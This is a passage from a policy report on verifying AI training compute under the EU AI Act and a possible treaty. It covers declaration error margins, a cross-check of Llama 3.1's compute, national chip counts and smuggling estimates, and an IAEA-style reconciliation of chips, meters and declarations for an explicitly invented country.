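and the training takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24. A developer who applied the shortcut only to the training tokens would miss more than 60 percent of the total. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it.

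A hardware estimate automatically includes all this work if the developer counts every chip involved. It is less suitable when the same chips also run excluded work, such as safety tests, because total chip-hours do not show which operations belonged to which job.

### The permitted error

The Commission lets providers use either method or one of their own. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions.

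For a model reported at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25. That is accurate enough to show that the model exceeds the notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the permitted error, 1.1 × 10^25, is larger than the threshold, so if inspectors subtracted this declaration from a metered total, the difference could be off by more than an entire threshold-sized run.

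The margin also matters just below the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify yet, although the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and comparing the geometric mean with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. Averaging makes sense for deciding whether a model exceeds the threshold, but an inspector should keep both estimates because a large gap between them could be the only sign that something is missing.

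### A cross-check on Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good model for trying out this comparison because Meta published the inputs for both methods. Its technical paper gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and an MFU of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the stage of training. The model card, a shorter public description, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. Llama is a dense model, so the architecture estimate is

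6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

At an H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilization of about 35 percent, below the 38 to 43 percent Meta reported. At Meta's reported rates, the same chip-hours would have produced 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher figure exceeds the architecture estimate by 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly as much as the EU threshold itself.

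Part of the gap arises because the shortcut leaves out the calculations that relate each token to the others in a text, which grow with the text's length. Erben and colleagues compare the shortcut with a detailed calculation that includes them and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7 percent more.

Downtime probably accounts for much of the rest. Meta's utilization figures cover only the time the chips spent training, but the chip-hours may include interruptions for faults and maintenance. Meta wrote that useful training made up more than 90 percent of the time, so interruptions could have taken up to a tenth.

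| Calculation | Training FLOP | Chip-hours (million) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut formula | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 | 35% |
| Detailed count of operations | 4.06 × 10^25 | 30.84 | 37% |
| Detailed count, with 10 percent of the time lost | 4.06 × 10^25 | 27.76 | 41% |

Meta reported 41 percent for the main stage on 16,384 chips, which closes the gap completely, but only if the loss was 10 percent, the upper limit of what Meta's statement allows. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilization by only about 1 percent. If interruptions wasted no more than that, roughly 9 percent of the chip-hours would remain unexplained. Fine-tuning could account for a little of this if Meta included it in the chip-hours. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning added about 1 percent to the compute of the main run.

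None of this suggests that Meta hid anything, and all the estimates are within the Commission's 30 percent margin. But Meta supplied nearly all the inputs, and only the parameter count is easy to confirm independently, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters. A dishonest developer that understated its token count and chip-hours by the same proportion would leave the implied utilization unchanged. Even if it left out a fifth of the tokens but reported the chip-hours accurately, utilization would fall only from 35 to 28 percent, which is still plausible for a large training run.

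### Who could verify a declaration

The AI Office could do the same cross-check for models whose details are secret, since it can demand the documentation. It could also make a third estimate from the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report. They add that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer could understate its compute by half without raising suspicion. The Office would also need enough staff. The study's forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP range from 25 to about 2,000 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

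Cloud companies have more independent evidence, because their billing records show how many chips a developer used and for how long. These records give an upper limit on the training run's compute. They are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and a developer can spread its work over several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would also need other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for records to support a declaration.

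The outside evaluators promised in the White House accord have agreed to assess whether a company's safety controls work. An evaluator with access to the training systems could also compare the job logs with the declared compute, but the company would have to agree to the extra work and provide the logs.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so each company can presumably choose its own evaluator. To avoid the failures that verifiers in China's carbon market are accused of, an evaluator of training compute should work from original job logs and, ideally, be able to compare them with records the developer does not control.

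### Publication and trade secrets

An outsider can infer fairly little about a model from a published compute total. For instance, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP could mean 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, or 200 billion parameters and about 32 trillion tokens. For the same reason, an outsider can't check the total without knowing the inputs. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates for regulation, partly because, they say, developers may regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets, while hardware utilization is usually less sensitive.

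The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but it does not require the list to state the models' training compute. By contrast, anyone can look up a plant's verified emissions under the EU's emissions trading system, although generally only the operator, the verifier and the authorities hold the detailed fuel records behind them.

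Declarations could work the same way, with public totals and confidential inputs. Developers would still reveal roughly how much they had spent on a model, which some might prefer to hide from competitors. But researchers could compare a company's published totals with what they know about its chips, and former employees could notice if a large run was missing.

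## Counting a country's AI chips

A national chip total can reveal chips that declarations and meter readings miss. A government can build one by keeping a running account:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements.

Retirements are chips that have failed or been scrapped. If a country starts the year with 1 million H100-equivalents, produces none, imports 900,000, re-exports 150,000 and retires 50,000, it ends the year with 1.7 million.

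The calculation resembles estimating emissions from fuel supply, and it has the same weakness for countries that re-export most of what they import. Errors last longer, though, because chips stay in use for years. Missing a shipment of coal affects one year's estimate, but missing 20,000 chips leaves the total 20,000 too low until those chips wear out. The opening stock is the hardest term to estimate, because statisticians have to find chips that companies bought before anyone had to report them.

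Rapid growth has so far limited the effect of errors in the opening figure. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a compiler's opening figure is 30 percent too low but all the new chips are counted, the error shrinks to 10 percent once the stock has tripled.

Retirements currently have little effect on the total because most capacity is recent. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips more than four years old would make up less than 3 percent of total capacity. A treaty that stopped this growth would make retirements important. With flat sales and chips that last five years, a fifth of the stock would retire every year, and an owner could report working chips as dead and move them to a hidden site. To prevent this,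 inspectors would have to see the dead chips or watch someone destroy them.

### Estimating chips from sales

A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, so the world total is easier to estimate than any one country's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, focuses on Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, though 16-bit arithmetic usually gives similar ratios between chips.

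Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting the revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price, according to its *Methodology* for the sales data. The count is sensitive to that price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, which works out to about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

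Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on Epoch's estimates when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence for the model because Epoch raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures. The Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips, or 15 percent, below his, and Epoch has not resolved the difference. At a little over two H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, the gap is about 1 million H100-equivalents.

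Most of Epoch's 90 percent ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. A treaty authority could narrow these ranges considerably if designers and factories had to hand over their shipping records, since it wouldn't have to guess prices. It should also start counting at the factory, because sales figures leave out unsold chips that Nvidia and others hold in stock.

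### Owners, locations and users

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips and where they are. The ownership shares below come from its analysis of the five largest US cloud and technology companies and from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The shares by country come from its *AI chips*, which summarizes a newer database of chip imports.

| Group | Share of world AI compute | Date | Main evidence |
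|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 | Chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates |
| Owned by Google alone | About 25% | Published April 2026 | The same, with a separate model for Google's own chips |
| Located in the United States | 72% | Since 2022, published October 2026 | Customs records and production data |
| Located in China | About 10% | Since 2022, published October 2026 | Customs records and production data, including Chinese-made chips |

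Google's share is about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Chips that Google designed itself account for almost 4 million of the 5 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

The near match between 71 and 72 percent is a coincidence. The five companies have some of their chips abroad, and other companies own chips in the United States. If an American cloud company rents out a data center in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, the chips count towards Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by use.

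The hardest thing to establish is who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it even though they are among the largest users. In September 2026, Epoch added a separate database of chip users, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. It covers five developers and relies partly on what they have disclosed about their power capacity. It counts compute for research, training and serving users together, so it can't show how much went into training.

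Ownership records can also count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that, until a correction in April 2026, Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners. This error added around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to the world total. After the correction, the ownership total matched the sales total. The two should match because every chip sold has one owner.

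Estimates of each country's share depend heavily on the method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's cluster data for China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. The estimate of China's share could still be too high if the list missed even more chips elsewhere. China's actual share may also have fallen since then.

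### Chips sold and chips found

The sales total doesn't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI's researchers look for large data centers in news reports, building permits and satellite images. By 30 November 2026, they had identified 99 sites, which together had enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

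An AI data center gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to sit outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate a building's cooling capacity from the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Most sites are harder to check, and Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

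The researchers then divide the power by the per-chip consumption of the chips they think are inside. If they don't know the chip model, they infer it from Epoch's own estimates of what the owner has been buying. An error in those estimates could therefore affect both the site total and the sales total. The choice of chip model greatly affects the result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its entry on a data center in Inner Mongolia, estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has almost 1,200 per megawatt.

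On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it had identified contained 45 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. *AI data centers*, also from Epoch AI, gives 44 percent for mid-September. The researchers kept finding sites, but the world total was growing too. If the world total were 20 million H100-equivalents, 45 percent coverage would leave 11 million without a known location, with a range of 4.4 to 14 million.

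| Cause of the gap | How it arises | What could help explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and storage | Chips are in transit, at a server maker or in a buyer's warehouse | Delivery and stock records |
| Small sites | Many data centers below 100 MW attract little attention | Purchase and electricity records |
| Unidentified large sites | There are no public permits or news reports, or the cooling isn't visible from above | Grid connections and inspections |
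| Older sites | Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 | Lists of older clusters |
| Failures | Dead chips remain in the sales total | Repair and scrapping records |
| Smuggling | Sellers and authorities lose track of the chips | Customs data and investigations |
| Estimation errors | Researchers assume the wrong price, power or chip model | Designers' and operators' own figures |

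Delivery delays can explain a substantial part of the gap between chips sold and chips found in data centers. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all chips ever sold, so a three-month delay between sale and installation would leave about a fifth of them outside any working data center. Epoch compares its sites with deployed capacity, so it has presumably allowed for some of this delay. A comparison with raw sales would need a separate adjustment.

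"Small" sites can also hold many chips. Under the assumptions used earlier for metering, a site just below 100 MW could run about 64,000 H100s, more than six times as many as the 10,000-chip training run used.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling probably explains only a small part of the worldwide gap, but it could change China's total considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

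The estimate combines two methods, one of which tracks chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations allege that companies and individuals diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, although most of these allegations haven't been proven in court. Epoch lowers this total to account for exaggeration and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

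The detection rate affects the estimate most. If investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling, 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000, compared with 3 million if they had found 10 percent. Epoch's central assumption is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its text gives a likely range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60. After all adjustments, this method gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

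The other method starts with sellers in China. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then adds sales that bypass these vendors. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Nearly every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer, so estimates of chips diverted and chips sold should roughly agree. They do, but their ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap anyway. Epoch's researchers average the two estimates, which produces a combined range narrower than either. This is reasonable only to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent, and both rely partly on several of the same smuggling cases.

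Other estimates are lower but don't contradict Epoch's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). Part of their evidence was a search of online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips and implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figures and Epoch borrowed part of its method, so their similar results only modestly support any of the estimates.

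Trade statistics provide another kind of evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch resembles the one in China's coal statistics, where one province recorded buying coal that no other province recorded selling. An exporter evading US controls has more reason to hide a shipment than the buyer does, because China does not prohibit the sale of these chips. If the whole $3.2 billion difference is AI servers, it represents about 65,000 to 90,000 chips at $35,000 to $49,000 per chip. Ordinary servers and differences in customs valuation could explain some of it.

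Comparing import and site records for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is close to what a treaty inspector would do. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's records of the company's sites listed about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so are unexplained. They may have gone to China, but Epoch's model allows for none having done so. Someone would have to check transit and storage records before attributing the difference to smuggling.

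A Chinese total is available for comparison. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites data from a Chinese computing conference that put the country's capacity at 788 exaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025. This equals

7.88 × 10^20 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 800,000 H100s.

The market research firm IDC expected the figure to reach the equivalent of about 1.05 million H100s by the end of the year. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by then, or nearly 1.9 million including smuggled chips. The Chinese figure may be lower because it leaves out smuggled chips, certain data centers, or chips that companies had not yet installed.

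### Current rules on chip location

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. The rules mainly limit where companies may send chips. They generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries, subject to sanctions and limits on use. A seller can comply when it exports chips without anyone knowing where they are a year later.

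Some rules restrict where chips can be used after they are sold. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators require Chinese customers to use their Nvidia H200 chips only inside China. But Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so a company that followed both rules would have little use for an H200.

A condition on where someone uses a chip is much weaker than a register of each chip's location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that, to enforce its existing policies, the US government needs something like a know-your-customer rule, which would make companies identify their customers. It also expresses the hope that the government secretly has a credible estimate of China's chips.

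### The MIRI draft agreement

A treaty could require a much more complete count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a treaty, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. They think such AI could cause human extinction and that a halt might have to last decades.

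Their proposal would ban training runs above a limit such as 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's notification threshold and about a fortieth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Owners would have to declare their chips, while police and intelligence agencies looked for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites). The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated.

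Owners would then have to move their chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a large concentration of chips elsewhere, for example more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored chips and would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of the inspections.

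The 16-chip limit fits the upper training limit well. At 40 percent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or almost five years, to perform 10^24 FLOP. They could pass the lower limit of 10^22 in 18 days, however, so a small owner could do a run that needed approval without any inspector nearby. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, these times fall to about two years and one week.

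Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of chips, but about 320 H100s could reach their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in three months. Epoch's estimate of the number of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a difference equal to about 4,000 clusters of that size. Inspectors would need a register of individual chips, because a statistical total could not be precise enough to reveal one such cluster. A small breach might not be dangerous, since the limit is far below the compute used to train the largest models. But better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute, which is one reason the proposal also restricts AI research.

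According to the paper, its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but less so as AI advances. The paper acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will to implement it.

### Capping chips and capping training

A simpler treaty could cap the number of chips in each country. Inspectors would need a complete count but no record of how the chips were used, because a chip would count towards the cap whether it trained a model, served users or sat in storage. Capping ownership instead would be harder to enforce, because a company can rent chips or share ownership with investors, whereas inspectors can check where chips are by visiting a building.

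Even this count would have to be much better than the present ones. If China had exactly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources at the end of 2025, adding the estimated range for smuggled chips would give a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million. Nobody could tell from those estimates whether China was complying with a cap of 2 million.

A chip cap also does little to limit the size of a training run. If one developer could use 1 million H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. To make such a run impossible within a year, a cap would have to be as low as

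10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 790 chips.

This would also rule out most other uses of AI in that country. A treaty that allows those uses but limits training therefore needs records of what the chips do. It still needs the complete count, because inspectors have no records for a chip they don't know about.

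## A worked reconciliation of chips, meters and declarations

A government with a chip count, meter readings and declarations could arrange them in a table like the EU's Annex XII, with an independent total, the reported figures, their share of the total and a comment. The tables below do this for an invented country over one calendar year, and every figure in them is made up. No treaty prescribes accounts of this kind.

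Suppose the country has signed a treaty that caps any single training run at 10^26 FLOP. The smallest violation would be a run just over that size, so the accounts help enforce the treaty only if they can reveal a run that large.

### The chip account

| Row | H100-equivalents | Share | Source or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip total, average for the year | 1,100,000 | 100% | Production, trade and retirement data |
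| Reporting sites | 900,000 | 82% | Operators' hardware lists |
| Small sites | 90,000 | 8% | Estimate from purchase records |
| Storage | 70,000 | 6% | Warehouse records |
| Residual | 40,000 | 4% | Unexplained |

The compiler uses an average because a chip that arrived in December could not have done much work that year.

At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilization, a chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. One run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

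10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours.

If the 40,000 unexplained chips were active 80 percent of the time, they could do four such runs in a year. But the chips may not exist. A 5 percent error in the national total would be 55,000 chips, more than the residual, and Epoch AI's published estimates of chip numbers are less precise than that.

About 9,900 chips, less than 1 percent of the national stock, are enough to complete one run in a year. Better statistics would help, but a compiler who works from revenue and customs data is unlikely ever to detect a gap that small, so the treaty would need a register of individual chips.

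The storage row matters more than its size suggests, because the 70,000 stored chips could finish a run in 41 days if someone connected them and ran them together. A warehouse record from January doesn't show where the chips were in March.

### The use account

| Row | Billion chip-hours | Share of metered use | Source or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered use at reporting sites | 6.3 | 100% | Power meters, idle time excluded |
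| Domestic developers, all declared use | 5.4 | | Declarations |
| Of which abroad | −0.5 | | Host countries should have matching entries |
| Domestic developers, use at home | 4.9 | 78% | |
| Foreign customers | 0.9 | 14% | Cloud companies' billing records |
| Science and engineering | 0.3 | 5% | Work other than AI |
| Residual | 0.2 | 3% | Unexplained |

The residual is 3.2 percent of metered use. In an emissions inventory that would be a good result, since the reference approach and the sector estimates often differ by up to 5 percent. Here it amounts to

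0.2 × 10^9 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP,

or nearly three runs at the cap.

Ordinary bookkeeping errors could create a gap of this size or hide one. The 900,000 chips at reporting sites had 7.9 billion chip-hours available, of which 80 percent were counted as active and 1.6 billion as idle. If 5 percent of the hours counted as idle were really active, the account would be missing 79 million chip-hours, more than a run uses.

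Cross-border use can cause larger errors. If the compiler forgot to subtract the 0.5 billion chip-hours that domestic developers used abroad, explained use would come to 6.6 billion, or 105 percent of metered use, which would at least attract attention because it exceeds 100 percent. If the compiler forgot the foreign customers instead, the residual would rise to 1.1 billion chip-hours, enough for almost 16 runs, even though 0.9 billion of it was legitimate use by those customers.

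The science row covers enough compute for four runs, so inspectors can't accept it without checking. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check such work. Inspectors could examine the code or the way data move between chips, or use a test designed for that type of calculation. Where the work isn't sensitive, its owner could show it to them. Some of it could move to ordinary processors, which would remove it from the account.

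The table uses chip-hours because counting operations would add another source of disagreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which rates compute accounting as moderately feasible, gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of repeated calculations. Declared chip-hours would include the repeated work, so this gap would not appear. However, chip-hours do not measure efficiency. If the unexplained chips ran at 50 percent utilization, the residual would be 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

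### How nuclear inspectors judge a gap

Nuclear inspectors have a method for deciding whether an unexplained gap matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary explains the accounting. A plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", and for each of them the operator calculates

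material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and finds 507 kg at the final count, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Scales and laboratory analyses are never exact, so the gap may exist even if nobody took any uranium. Inspectors combine the uncertainties of all four quantities into a standard error, which is the typical size of the gap when nothing is missing. If the standard error is 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is not unusual.

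Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would be dangerous. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

At a large plant, the standard error can exceed a significant quantity. The IAEA expects standard errors of 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants, 0.3 percent at plants that make uranium fuel and 1 percent at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. A hypothetical plant of the last type that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would have a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the material balance alone could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

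Inspectors therefore need other evidence, and the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and inspections. Seals would suit the invented country's 70,000 stored chips, because an inspector could see whether anyone had opened the containers.

The IAEA expects a gap of exactly zero for countable items, and any other result points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. Only powders, liquids and other bulk material should show small gaps. Chips are countable items, so a register of their serial numbers should balance exactly. The inventory guidelines treat a perfect match as suspicious, but they are about independent estimates, whereas two people who count the same 100 servers should both get 100.

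Chip-hours are more like bulk nuclear material, since meters and declarations will never agree exactly. Figures for use abroad won't match exactly either. When nuclear material moves, the IAEA compares the sender's figure with the recipient's measurement. If the invented country's developers declared 500 million chip-hours abroad and the host countries' sites recorded 480 million, the difference would be 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the governments on both sides would have to look for it.

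### Looking for one run in a national total

For this treaty, the obvious significant quantity is one run of 10^26 FLOP. This limit is more arbitrary than 8 kg of plutonium. Baker and colleagues note that small differences in training compute tend to produce small differences in performance, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be nearly as capable as one trained at the limit.

Suppose the treaty authority accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing and wants a 95 percent chance of detecting a hidden run. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it must set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, and the hidden run must exceed that level by another 1.645. Hence

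largest acceptable standard error = 69.4 million ÷ 3.29 ≈ 21.1 million chip-hours,

or about 0.33 percent of metered use. The IAEA gives 1 percent as a typical false-alarm rate, which would tighten the limit to 0.28 percent.

This is roughly the accuracy expected of a uranium fuel plant, where workers can weigh a drum again if the result looks wrong. A national compute account would probably be much less accurate. Say the standard error is 1 percent for metered use, 2 percent for domestic developers' declarations, 5 percent for foreign customers and 10 percent for science. If these errors are independent of each other, they combine to

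√(63² + 98² + 45² + 30²) ≈ 128 million chip-hours,

or 2 percent of metered use. The alarm would then go off at 211 million chip-hours. The residual of 200 million would not trigger it, although it is large enough for nearly three runs. One hidden run would trigger the alarm only 13 percent of the time. The authority would have a 95 percent chance of noticing only if about six runs were missing.

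These figures are guesses, but a more favorable assumption leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the country has 18 sites with 50,000 chips each, and each site's account has a standard error of 2.2 percent. If the errors at different sites are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the national standard error is 0.52 percent, which is still too high. If every site uses the same faulty type of meter, the errors do not cancel at all.

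Baker and colleagues also say, in general terms, that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error, particularly where inspectors rely on power sensors.

### Which check belongs at which level

A hidden run is much easier to find in the accounts of a single site. In the table, chips are assumed to be active 80 percent of the time.

| Account | Metered chip-hours | One run of 10^26 FLOP as a share | Largest acceptable standard error |
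|---|---|---|---|
| Country, one year | 6.3 billion | 1.1% | 0.33% |
| Site with 50,000 chips, one year | 350 million | 20% | 6% |
| Site with 50,000 chips, one quarter | 88 million | 79% | 24% |
| Site with 1.5 million chips, one year | 10.5 billion | 0.7% | 0.2% |

With a standard error of 2.2 percent, the alarm at the 50,000-chip site would go off at about 13 million chip-hours a year, and a hidden run is more than five times that size.

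The last row is about the size of Colossus 2, which holds more chips than the whole invented country. An account for such a site would be no better at revealing a run than a national account. Under the IAEA's rule, the size of a balance area should depend on how accurately the operator can close the balance. A very large data center would therefore need separate accounts for each building or cluster.

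Site accounts can also miss a run that is split across many sites. If a developer spread one run evenly over 18 sites, each site's share would be 3.9 million chip-hours, or 1.1 percent of the site's yearly use, which is well below the alarm threshold. Training across many sites is harder because the chips must exchange results over slower connections, but inspectors shouldn't count on that to prevent it. They would also have to add up the gaps at all the sites one developer uses and look for small gaps in the same direction.

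The chip account therefore belongs at the national level, since only a national total can reveal chips at undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues think declarations and a search for hidden clusters would be enough for a treaty that capped only chip ownership. The comparison between meters and declarations should be made at each site or cluster, at least every quarter. To find out whether a declared run stayed below the cap, inspectors have to examine its job logs and rerun parts of it. The national use account is mainly useful for checking that every site and type of user is included and that different countries' accounts agree.

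The tolerance should therefore be a number of chip-hours, not a percentage. Applied to the national account, the EU's 5 percent tolerance for air pollutants would allow a discrepancy of 315 million chip-hours, or four and a half runs. At a 50,000-chip site, it would allow a quarter of a run.

More accounts also mean more false alarms. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each of 18 honest sites, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one will fail its yearly test. At 1 percent, the chance is 17 percent. A fairly high false-alarm rate is acceptable if the first response to a failed test is only a question to the site, but not if it is a shutdown.

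### Rules for keeping the accounts

Every chip, site and training run needs an identifier that stays the same across all records. The IAEA does not allow two batches in the same balance area to have the same identifier at the same time. A run's identifier matters most when the work crosses a border. If a developer does half of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run in each of two countries, both countries' accounts balance and each shows a run below the cap. Inspectors can see the violation only if someone adds the two halves together.

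Codes for missing entries need stricter definitions than those in Annex XII, which lets a government mark an entry "negligible" if it is less than 5 percent of its category. In the use account, an entry that size could hide several runs. A compute treaty could limit the code to entries of at most a tenth of a run, about 7 million chip-hours, and set a second limit on the sum of all such entries. Without the second limit, 20 negligible entries could add up to two runs. An entry marked "confidential" should still count towards the total.

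All the records must cover the same period, and developers must assign chip-hours to the month in which they used them. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips from 1 December to late January and declares all the chip-hours when the run finishes. The first year's account will then have 37 million unexplained chip-hours, and the second year's will be short by the same number. Either gap is large enough to trigger an alarm at the site even though nobody has done anything wrong.

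Corrections are unavoidable, but they can also be used to hide a gap. Under IAEA rules, a correction must identify the earlier entry that it changes. The agency also warns that unverified corrections and losses can be used to set the amount unaccounted for to any desired value. A compute authority should therefore collect the meter readings and the declarations before either side sees the other's figures, keep the original versions, and ask for evidence when a later correction closes a gap.

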